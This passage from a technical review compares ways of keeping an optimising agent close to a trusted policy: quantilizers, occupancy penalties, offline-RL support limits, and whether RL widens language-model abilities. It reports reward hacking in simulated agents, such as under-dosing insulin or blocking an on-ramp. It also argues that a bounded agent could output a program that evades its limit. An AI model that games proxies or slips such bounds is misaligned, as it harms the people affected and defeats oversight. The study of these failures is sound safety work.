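Without that assumption, designers can have the agent quantilize once, over whole sequences. This restores the original bound but leaves the agent little room to improve on the trusted policy. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 two-way choices, and one option in each is worth a point. A trusted policy that picks either option with equal probability averages 500 points. The best tenth of its sequences average about 528, because the totals of long random sequences cluster near the average. An agent that quantilizes at each step with q = 0.5 gets all 1,000 points, but it makes its chosen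 sequence 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

### Quantilal control

Kosoy extended Taylor's approach to cases where one choice affects the next. The setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In quantilal control, the limit applies to how often the agent visits each state, whatever actions take it there.

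Each state s carries an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative. Designers know only that the trusted policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent then maximises

average reward − η · maxₛ [ μ_π(s) / μ_τ(s) ]

Here μ_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ_τ(s) is the same share for the trusted policy. These shares are called occupancy measures. The weight η sets the strength of the penalty.

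Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) derives the second term by imagining an adversary who chooses the penalties. The adversary does the most harm by placing a penalty of 1/μ_τ(s) on the state whose share the agent has increased by the largest factor, and no penalty on any other state. The trusted policy's average penalty is then 1, and the agent's is μ_π(s)/μ_τ(s).

In the 20-step example, let each choice be a step left or right along a line, and let the state be the agent's position. The agent can reach position 20 only by going right every time. An agent that always goes right visits that position 1,048,576 times as often as the trusted policy does, and the formula penalizes it accordingly. A cap of 2 on the probability ratio for each action would have allowed this behavior.

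Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best policy efficiently, at first approximately and then exactly, with a linear program. The policy needs to know only the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it may have to choose actions at random.

The method assumes that harm is a sum of penalties attached to states. Suppose the agent goes right, left, right, left for the whole walk. It stays at positions 0 and 1, which it visits at most 3.7 times as often as the trusted policy does. Yet the trusted policy follows that exact sequence only once in 1,048,576 runs. If the danger lies in the order of the steps, as it does with the clerk, quantilal control offers little protection unless the state records that order. But recording the full order would make every history a separate state, which is too many states for even an efficient algorithm to handle.

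The linear program also requires a known environment. Kosoy hoped to extend the method to agents that are still learning about their environment, and to combine it with asking an advisor for help. The advisor would then no longer have to avoid traps perfectly, but the agent's possible loss would include a term for the rate at which the advisor falls into them.

### The bounded-output argument

The strength of an optimiser can also be measured in bits. Picking one of 2ⁿ equally likely options takes n bits, so the agent that always follows its favourite 20-step sequence uses 20 bits. One critic argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is about as strong as a perfect optimiser that can output only n bits. The argument compares them in both directions:

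1. Suppose the trusted policy acts at random, and that any strategy with an n-bit description comes up with probability at least 2^−(n+c), for some modest constant c. The best of these strategies then makes up at least that fraction of the policy's behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) therefore chooses only strategies that are at least as good.
2. Now let a pseudo-random generator list random strategies in a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ. Its place in the list takes n bits to write, plus a constant. An optimiser with that much output can name the strategy and do about as well as the quantilizer.

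The critic concludes that quantilizers are a failure, since MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that approach.

The risk depends on what a few bits of optimisation can achieve. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applies only 3.3 bits. But if an action can be a program, or a series of actions can type one, the agent needs only enough bits to specify a program that does the rest of the optimising. At the earlier estimate of 3,200 bits for a simple search procedure, an agent with a ratio cap of 2 could write it in 3,200 choices between two equally likely options, without making any keystroke more than twice as likely as under the trusted policy.

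One reply is that nobody would choose random behaviour as the trusted policy. Random motor commands make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to get anything useful from them. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 then does better than they do, and it applies its two bits of selection only to things a person might have done.

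This reply is convincing for a single choice with a moderate q, but weaker for an agent that quantilizes at every step, since each step supplies more bits. A human reference can also reduce the number of bits needed to produce a dangerous program, because a programmer is far more likely than someone hitting random keys to type a working search procedure.

### Penalising occupancy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, test a limit on occupancy in larger environments. One is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent controls the insulin dose and the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In their example, an agent tends to give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy. Its action probabilities stay close to the trusted policy's, but the small reductions add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy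 range.

They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation r, above zero, with the true reward across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, is when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Let ΔU be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy, and ΔV its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Their Theorem 5.1 is then

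ΔV ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔU − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof treats the proxy, in standard units, as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the trusted policy, the error averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further gain in proxy reward must come from true reward.

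With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, because the bound is negative. The agent must also satisfy the support constraint on state-action pairs.

Designers can therefore subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the agent should stay closer to the trusted policy when the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the bound can never rise above zero even though a better policy exists within the support.

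They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee. Their construction uses a small change in probability that has a lasting effect. Suppose the trusted policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from a good state to a permanent bad one. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half its discounted time in each. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, so the agent raises the probability to 2% and spends two thirds of its discounted time there. This adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step in the good state. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the damage is the same but the divergence is a tenth as large.

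The theorem applies to penalties that are averaged over steps, as the reward is. In both versions of the example, the discounted total is about 0.13 nats, so a penalty on the total would not shrink as the run got longer.

The experiments covered five tasks. In the traffic task, the agent controlled a few cars among human drivers, and the proxy reward was average speed. Without a limit, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp forever, which kept highway traffic fast but stranded everyone behind it. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The penalties are chi-squared, with the best weight the researchers tried.

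| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | – |

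Both penalties prevented the worst behaviour, but the occupancy penalty was better in all four tasks where they differed. Taking the result of training on the true reward as the maximum, it achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the insulin and traffic tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The action penalty produced no improvement in the insulin and pandemic tasks.

Performance also depends on what the occupancy measure counts. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty that counted only states did much worse (−2.18) than the penalty on actions. In the pandemic task, counting only states worked better than counting both states and actions.

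### Estimating and enforcing whole-run limits

The main objection to occupancy penalties is that they are hard to compute. A program can look up the probability of an action, but it can't look up how often a policy will visit a state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. In each round of training, they

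1. run both policies in the environment;
2. train the discriminator on the results, so that its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures;
3. lower the agent's reward wherever the estimated ratio is high;
4. train the agent on the adjusted reward.

In the insulin task, the estimates were close to the exact ratios. But the method needs a steady supply of runs from both policies, and the agent has to try a course of action before the program can penalise it. That is fine in a simulator, but it doesn't make exploration safe where mistakes are permanent. Rare states are also a problem. The training batches held between 3,000 and 100,000 steps, so a state that the trusted policy visits once in a million steps would usually be missing from even the largest batch, and the discriminator would have to estimate without examples whether the policy ever goes there.

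The theorem's penalty weight depends on r, the correlation with a true reward that nobody can specify. Estimating r from a sample of rated behaviour could be badly misleading. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in ordinary behaviour and the true reward has a variance of 1, but the trusted policy also has a one-in-a-million chance per step of losing 10,000. This adds 100 to the variance and lowers the real correlation to about 0.09. The theorem then requires a penalty more than twice as heavy as the one designers would choose, because their sample would probably not include such a loss. The experiments avoided this problem by trying many weights and reporting the one with the highest true reward. However, the occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties.

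A limit on the whole sequence of actions is much easier to enforce. The environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel when a program compares how likely two policies are to produce a sequence. This leaves the product of the ratios of the action probabilities, or the sum of their logarithms, which the program can update before every action. Cohen and colleagues' agents had a budget of this kind. Such a budget also limits the KL divergence between the occupancy measures to at most the same total, because the states an agent visits depend on its actions.

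A drawback of such a budget is that it counts every difference from the trusted policy, including harmless ones. The walker who alternates right and left uses 13.9 nats, as much as the one who walks straight to position 20, although it only moves between two positions that the trusted policy often visits. A language model can use up its budget on harmless differences in wording. An occupancy penalty ignores variations that lead to the same places, which is useful for harmless variations but dangerous when the route matters.

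Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two measures give the same KL divergence for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. This also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because only one series of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the measures to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but whether they do depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the full transcript, each state has only one history, and the measures stay equal. If the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a company's payment system, many transcripts can lead to the same state, and designers have to estimate how often each policy would reach it.

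## Support limits and closeness limits compared in learning from fixed data

Designers can keep an agent within the trusted policy's support, or keep its action probabilities close to the policy's. Most experiments comparing these limits come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Researchers in this field have compared the two on dozens of datasets, though their reason for using limits has little to do with catastrophe.

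### Unreliable values for missing actions

Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list healthcare, education, robotics and driving as areas where new trials are costly or dangerous but old records are plentiful. An agent that learns from such a record usually estimates a value Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

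r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over every possible next action a′. If the record has no example of some action in s′ or anywhere similar, nothing ties that action's estimate to the truth. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the maximum selects them.

If ten actions are equally good in every situation, and each value estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. Training passes this error back to the previous situation, where the maximum adds another 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the overestimate can build up to about 150. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent cannot try it. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such an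 agent as "chasing hallucinations".

A limit keeps the agent to actions whose values it can estimate. The policy that produced the data need not be safe or even competent, and some standard datasets come from simulated robots that move at random. If the data came from reckless drivers, an agent under a support limit may drive as recklessly as any of them. The experiments are still relevant to safety because an optimiser exploits overestimated values just as it exploits flaws in a proxy reward.

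### Baseline bootstrapping, BCQ and BEAR

In 2017, Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which copies the old policy wherever data are scarce. If an action appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given situation, the agent takes it there with the same probability as the old policy. The agent gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

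Suppose the trusted policy in the four-action table leaves a record of 900 As, 99 Bs and one C, and the agent needs at least 50 examples of an action before it can change that action's probability. It has to keep C at 0.1% and D at zero, so it takes B the other 99.9% of the time. Its expected proxy reward rises from 1.2 to 3.0, while its expected harm stays at 1. The rule in effect sets a ratio cap of 1 for rarely recorded actions. This is the best result of any rule so far that still allows C, but the agent has to know the trusted policy's probabilities, and counting works only when situations recur.

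BCQ and BEAR, both presented at conferences in 2019, are methods for continuous actions and for settings such as robotics, where the same situation seldom recurs. BCQ trains a generative model on the recorded actions, draws several candidates from it, adjusts each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BEAR maximises estimated value while trying to keep the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) below a threshold. MMD measures the distance between samples of the agent's actions and samples from a learned copy of the recorded policy. BEAR's designers intended this limit to approximate a support constraint.

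In practice, BEAR's support limit acted as a heavy closeness penalty. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested BEAR on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps each. BEAR automatically increases its penalty whenever the distance exceeds the threshold, and the agent almost never met the limit, so the penalty kept growing throughout training. A fixed penalty did slightly better. Wu and colleagues concluded that many simple closeness penalties perform well without the added complexity.

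*BRAC+* (2021) also found that, on datasets mixing two different behaviours, MMD gave low penalties to actions that neither behaviour included. On two such datasets, agents trained with MMD did no better than plain imitation, and agents trained with a KL penalty did far better. So the early comparisons favoured closeness, but they tested a poor approximation of the support constraint.

### Records with uneven variety

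Nearly all human drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a single penalty weight can't suit both situations. A weight that keeps the agent from running the light also makes it copy the average merge.

A made-up maze gives a numerical example. In a wide room, the recorded policy takes the best action 5% of the time, and that action is worth 1 more than the others. In a narrow corridor, it steers into the wall 0.1% of the time, and the agent mistakenly values this at 2 more than going forward. The table gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty and under a support threshold:

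| Limit | Takes the best action in the room | Hits the wall in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, w = 1 | 13% | 0.7% |
| KL penalty, w = 0.2 | 89% | 96% |
| Threshold of 1% | 100% | 0 |

Singh and colleagues built a maze of this kind and tested two closeness methods on it, AWR and conservative Q-learning (CQL). Under strong limits, both copied the aimless movements recorded in the rooms and never reached the goal. Under weaker limits, they failed to avoid the corridor walls.

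They also prove a bound on how much a closeness method can improve on the recorded policy, using the quantity

C = average of [ √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) ]²

Here D(s) is the agent's divergence from the recorded policy in situation s, μ(s) is how often s appears in the record, and the average is over pairs of situations the agent visits. When C is large, being confident that the agent won't perform far below the recorded policy requires a heavy penalty, which leaves little room for improvement. The bound holds even for the best possible weight.

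Their remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions the agent favours and raises those of recorded actions. CQL therefore also raises the values of bad actions that are common in the record. ReDS trains a second policy to find these common but bad actions, and lowers their values too. In the rooms, the agent can then avoid most of the recorded actions. In the corridors, where the recorded actions are nearly all alike, the original limit still applies. ReDS succeeded in 80% of attempts at the maze.

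Singh and colleagues then made harder datasets for AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. They also tested a robot arm that works from camera images:

| Task | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy record | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased record | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy record | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased record | 50 | 45 |
| Picking and placing an object | 6.5 | 15.1 |
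| Sorting into bins, easy | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sorting into bins, hard | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The gains are largest where the variety of actions differs most between situations, as the theory predicts. The two methods are about equal in easy bin sorting and the biased mazes, where it differs less. ReDS also did better overall on ten Atari games. The maze results come from only three training runs per method, and the researchers picked the best saved version of each agent by testing it in the maze. BEAR scored zero in all four mazes, so a method described as a support constraint does not necessarily perform well.

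### Keeping the support without the pull

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each action's recorded probability by exp(Q/w), so common actions start with an advantage. Xiao and colleagues remove that advantage by dividing the recorded probability out again. This gives the in-sample softmax policy:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/w) if τ(a|s) > 0, and π(a|s) = 0 otherwise

where τ is now the recorded policy. An action's frequency no longer matters as long as it isn't zero. As w approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action in the support.

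The formula seems to require a list of every action in the support, but the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 can be rewritten:

Σ exp(Q(s, a)/w) over supported actions = average of exp(Q(s, a)/w) / τ(a|s) over recorded actions

The right-hand side uses only recorded actions. Training still requires a learned copy to supply τ, but the program evaluates the copy only on those actions. An error in the copy can still matter, because if the copy gives an action a tenth of its true probability, that action counts ten times too much.

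Xiao and colleagues first tested this on a small grid of four rooms and deliberately started every value estimate too high. The new method found the same policy as an ideal method that knew exactly which actions were missing from the data. Ordinary Q-learning sometimes failed completely when actions were missing. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values with an average that gives more weight to the better actions in the data, did badly when most of the recorded actions were poor. On four simulated robots, the new method was the best or close to the best at nearly every task.

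Only the formula is guaranteed to stay within the support. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network can give some probability to unseen actions, especially early in training, and they rely on later updates to reduce it.

Removing the pull towards common actions makes the policy much less safe. In the four-action table with w = 5, the in-sample softmax takes C 71% of the time, for an expected harm of 708, compared with 6 under the KL penalty.

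### Estimating the support

For continuous actions, a support method must estimate how densely the recorded actions cluster around any given action, and set a threshold density below which an action counts as outside the support. SPOT, a 2022 method, estimates this density with a variational autoencoder, a generative network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions, and penalises the agent by the negative logarithm of the density.

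Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this penalty still favours common actions within the support. They built a grid in which the recorded policy takes the correct action less and less often as it nears the goal. SPOT did well at first, but broke down once the wrong action had become much more common. Their own method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), charges nothing inside the support and a flat penalty λ outside it:

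maximise Q(s, a) − λ · [1 if the density of a is below the threshold, otherwise 0]

Because OSC's penalty is flat, a small error in the density near the boundary can change it from 0 to λ, while the same error changes SPOT's penalty only slightly. Gao and colleagues therefore estimate density with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. They add noise to an action and measure how well the model predicts that noise, since poor predictions suggest an unusual action. When they replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, OSC lost much of its advantage in many tasks.

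They also found that a moderate threshold worked best, because a very permissive one admitted rare actions with unreliable values and a very strict one excluded good actions. Performance was poor when λ was small, which makes sense because a finite penalty discourages actions without prohibiting them. In the four-action table, if the density threshold excludes D and λ is 50, D still looks better than any other action because its proxy reward is 100.

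A more flexible density model is not always more accurate. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a variational autoencoder performed about as well as a simple normal distribution on seven of nine datasets and worse on the other two. When they created unfamiliar actions by adding noise to recorded ones, the autoencoder assigned too high a likelihood to many of them, which weakened the limit where it was needed.

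*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents ANQ, a method that uses no density model and allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. The distance is larger around poor recorded actions, where the agent has more reason to search for something better, and smaller around good ones. Mao, Qu and colleagues prove that these neighbourhoods approximate the support if the record is large enough. But if each action consists of d numbers, halving the distance multiplies the required number of examples by at least 2^d, or 256 for a robot with eight joints. The theorem also concerns repeated examples in a single situation, which continuous records rarely contain.

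### Which limit works best

D4RL, the standard benchmark in this field, includes records from simulated robots that run or hop. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert. Mao and colleagues report results for several kinds of limit, which the table averages over three robots for each quality of record. TD3+BC penalises distance from the recorded actions, and IQL trains only on the recorded actions.

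| Recorded policy | TD3+BC (closeness) | IQL (recorded actions only) | SPOT (support) | ANQ (neighbourhoods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 105 | 105 | 105 | 106 |
| Partly trained | 64 | 64 | 77 | 82 |
| Random | 7 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

When the data come from an expert, the choice of limit hardly matters, because the common actions are already good. As the data get worse, the looser limits do increasingly better, although no method learns much from random movement. Mao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason by showing that if the KL divergence is at most 2ε and rewards run from 0 to R, the agent's return can exceed the recorded policy's by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)². The experiments are better evidence than this bound, because with γ = 0.99 and R = 1 no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound adds no restriction unless the divergence is below 0.00005 nats.

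AntMaze is different because the agent has to combine parts of several recorded routes and gets a reward only at the goal. On the six standard AntMaze datasets, IQL scores a total of 392, SPOT 360 and TD3+BC 120. When Mao and colleagues discarded part of the data, ANQ's lead over both IQL and SPOT grew. They suggest that SPOT has too few examples to model the recorded policy, and that IQL can't go beyond the few good actions that remain.

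Two further methods from 2026 try to choose the strictness of the limit automatically. One is Projective Implicit Q-Learning, or PIQL (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026), which makes two changes to IQL. It sets the optimism of its value estimates according to how closely the agent's policy matches the recorded one, instead of using a fixed number. It also replaces IQL's pull towards common actions with a support constraint, by weighting each recorded action by the agent's probability of taking it divided by the recorded policy's. Because PIQL makes both changes at once, its benchmark scores don't measure the support constraint's contribution separately.

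Han, Fang and colleagues go further and put the different limits on a single scale. Their optimal policy is

π(a|s) ∝ τ(a|s)^k · exp(Q(s, a)/w)

With k = 0, this is the in-sample softmax, and with k = 1 it is the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the four-action table with w = 5, k has a large effect on harm:

| k | A | B | C | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7% | 17.5% | 70.8% | 708 |
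| 0.5 | 58.9% | 29.2% | 11.9% | 119 |
| 1 | 85.4% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0007% | 0.007 |

A large k makes the agent almost always take the most common action, which is stricter than imitation, although Han, Fang and colleagues describe it as a form of imitation. Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts k during training to keep the recorded policy's average log-probability for the agent's actions above a set level. In tests on six datasets, ACPO beat fixed settings for support, KL and imitation. It often tightened the limit early in training, when value estimates were poor, and relaxed it later.

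The next table gives total scores on nine D4RL running and hopping datasets and on the six AntMaze datasets. A range means the papers report different totals for the same method.

| Method | Running and hopping | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 633–677 | 120–164 |
| CQL | 605–698 | 218–317 |
| IQL | 692 | 379–392 |
| SPOT | 773 | 360 |
| PIQL | 739 | 500 (older version) |
| ACPO | 803 | 432 |
| ANQ | 808 | 442 |
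| OSC | 818 | 374 |

Methods with looser limits generally score highest on the first set of tasks, but the order of the top three means little because only 15 points separate them, while CQL's reported totals on the same tasks differ by 93 points.

NeoRL2, a newer benchmark, has smaller datasets and tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and medicine. Over its seven tasks, ACPO scores 512 and PIQL 472, compared with 449 for TD3+BC, 435 for plain imitation and 397 for CQL. The recorded behaviour scores 426, more than CQL, so a learning algorithm can do worse than the behaviour it learns from.

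### Rare disasters

Average scores can hide rare disasters. *PIQL* bases each running and hopping score on 50 test runs, ten for each of five trained agents. If an agent caused a disaster in one run out of 1,000, a set of 50 runs would include no disasters about 95% of the time. Even if a test included disasters at their true rate and each one reduced a run's score from 90 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.09, less than the variation between training runs. The simulator also resets after each run, so a failure lowers only that run's score.

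These benchmarks also score agents on the same reward the agents learn from, so they test how well a limit protects against wrong value estimates, not against a reward that favours harm. Researchers often tune the limits by running the trained agents in the simulator. Wu and colleagues searched over five penalty strengths this way, which an engineer couldn't do with an agent that might be dangerous to run even once.

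ACPO's limit is a particular concern because it applies on average over all recorded situations. If one situation made up a thousandth of the record, an agent that always took a one-in-a-million action there would lower the average logarithm by only about 0.014. ACPO could easily offset this with higher values in other situations.

On SafetyHalfCheetah, a NeoRL2 task named for safety, no method matched the recorded behaviour's score of 73.6. CQL came closest with 71.2, followed by PIQL with 70.7, imitation with 70.2, TD3+BC with 68.6 and ACPO with 67.1. RAMBO, which trains its agent in a learned simulation of the environment, scored −422.4. These scores are again averages and cover only one task, but here the methods with the highest overall totals had no clear advantage over ordinary closeness limits.

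The experiments give good evidence about how optimisers treat rare actions. Value estimates are least reliable where examples are few, and an agent that can take rare actions freely tends to choose those whose value is overestimated. That is why OSC did worse with a very permissive threshold. Loose limits do well on the benchmarks because many of the records contain rare actions that are better than the common ones. If the rare actions were a surgeon's occasional mistakes, loose limits would let the agent repeat them. Researchers could test for this by adding a few harmful actions with high proxy rewards to a record and counting how often each method's agent takes them.

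## What too much caution costs

A limit tight enough to keep an agent from repeating a surgeon's rare mistakes also keeps it from making much use of the surgeon's rare good ideas. The limit entirely rules out actions the surgeon would never take, however well they might work.

### A drug the doctor never prescribes

Suppose a trusted doctor gives every patient an old drug that cures 60% of them. A new drug would cure 80%, but the doctor never prescribes it. An agent under the support constraint can't prescribe it either, so it cures 20 fewer patients in every 100 than it could. These missed cures are the agent's regret, which grows in proportion to the number of patients, as fast as it would in a trap.

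Experience doesn't help, because the agent only has experience with the old drug. Published trials of the new drug wouldn't help either, since the constraint depends only on what the doctor does. A ratio cap or a KL penalty has the same result, since both include the support constraint. Kosoy's algorithm can outperform its advisor only because Kosoy assumes the advisor takes an optimal action at least occasionally, and this doctor never does.

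If the doctor gives the new drug to 1% of patients, the limits differ. The table counts each cure as a reward of 1:

| Rule | Patients who get the new drug | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the doctor | 1% | 60.2% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 10% | 62.0% |
| KL penalty, w = 0.05 | 36% | 67.1% |
| Support constraint | 100% | 80.0% |

The support constraint does best here, but it does not distinguish a rare cure from a rare mistake. In the four-action table, it let the agent take the harmful action C every time.

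### Does training go beyond the base model?

For language models, it matters in practice how much good behaviour the starting policy can't produce. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model do things that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

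In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems on another benchmark. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones.

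ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, argued the opposite, that long training solves some problems the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose team included ProRL's first author, checked this question by question. On 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each, one ProRL model solved 48 that its base model had not, but failed more than three times as many, 175, that the base model had solved.

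Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. During training, a model typically makes only eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds on one attempt in eight, it is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, which is what pass@256 measures. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on its favourite solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-question mathematics exam, a gain of three questions, and by at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks.

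The clearest evidence of new ability comes from a model whose entire training is known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first taught a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers, including on problems too long to finish step by step within its output limit. In the two hardest groups, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into a valid shortcut it had never been shown. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, did something similar when simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 problems in the easiest group that required shortcuts and 4 of 40 in the hardest.

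Researchers still disagree about whether training can give a model new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would be one question. The experiments best fit the middle position taken in the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has but may produce new ones near the edge of its competence.

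### Low probability is not zero

These papers use "support" in two senses. In the exact sense, a language model's support contains every possible answer, because a softmax never gives a token zero probability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. If we take that definition literally, no training could expand the capability of a model that samples from its full softmax, because the base model would eventually produce the answer by chance.

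Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore use "empirical support", the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. This set also depends on the sampling method. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. An answer can then be in the model's support but impossible to produce with that sampling method.

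Failing a problem 1,024 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. If the model's true success rate is one in 1,000, it has a 36% chance of failing every time. Training can also produce successes that a test of individual problems would miss. Chen and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each of 20 passes, or 1.2 million attempts. If every problem had a success rate of one in 10,000, training would produce about 120 successes to reinforce, but 256 attempts at any one problem would have only a 2.5% chance of including a success.

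But if the probability of success is exactly zero, training has no successes to reinforce, and the agent is in the same position as the one that can't prescribe the new drug.

The exact support constraint would therefore have forbidden none of the gains in these experiments, just as it would forbid no harmful text. How much a stricter limit would reduce the gains depends on how far training has to move the model. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and its base model 12%. That is an eightfold increase on average, which a ratio cap of 10 could largely accommodate. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found would probably need a cap in the hundreds or more. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) suggests that searching over the base model's outputs may recover some of what training achieves, so designers could sometimes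 use more computation to get the gains without changing the policy.

Most of the benefit of RL may also come from changing only a few tokens. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A limit that allows large changes at a few positions could therefore keep most of the benefit. But 4% of a 5,000-token answer is 200 tokens, which is enough to change what an agent does, and finding out which tokens mattered required training the unrestricted model first.

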